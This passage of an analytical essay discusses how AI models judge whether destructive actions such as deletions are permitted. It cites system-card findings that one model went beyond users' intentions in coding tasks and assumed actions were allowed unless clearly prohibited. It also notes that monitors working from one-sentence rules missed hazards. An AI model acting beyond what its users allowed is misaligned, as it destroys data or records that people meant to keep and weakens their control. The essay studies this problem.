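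But progress has not been steady. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.88 on the overwriting test, better than the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI had stopped relying on extra cautionary prompts, but the system card also reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often in coding tasks. An earlier version of the card, quoted by Vaughan, described Sol as assuming that actions were allowed unless clearly prohibited. This problem may have little to do with the system's categories, because a system can identify exactly which deletions are permanent and still assume they are allowed.

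Capable models also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that when written guidance was unclear, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ less.

Capable models seem to agree more when the text is detailed. In Beno's study, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled the actions using a written rulebook, and Claude did so without seeing GPT-6's answers. They agreed on 99.9% of the labels. Most labels were easy, since only about 6% of those in the main test set marked a hazard, but the two models also agreed on every label for 96.6% of the actions. With only one-sentence rules, the best monitor missed nearly a tenth of the hazards.

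Greater capability may therefore reduce the number of examples a developer has to write, but it cannot determine what the developer means. A games studio may let an assistant delete old logs as long as a backup exists, but a hospital may treat the same deletion as destructive because it needs an unbroken record. An assistant that understands both of these ordinary human categories perfectly still has to find out which one applies.
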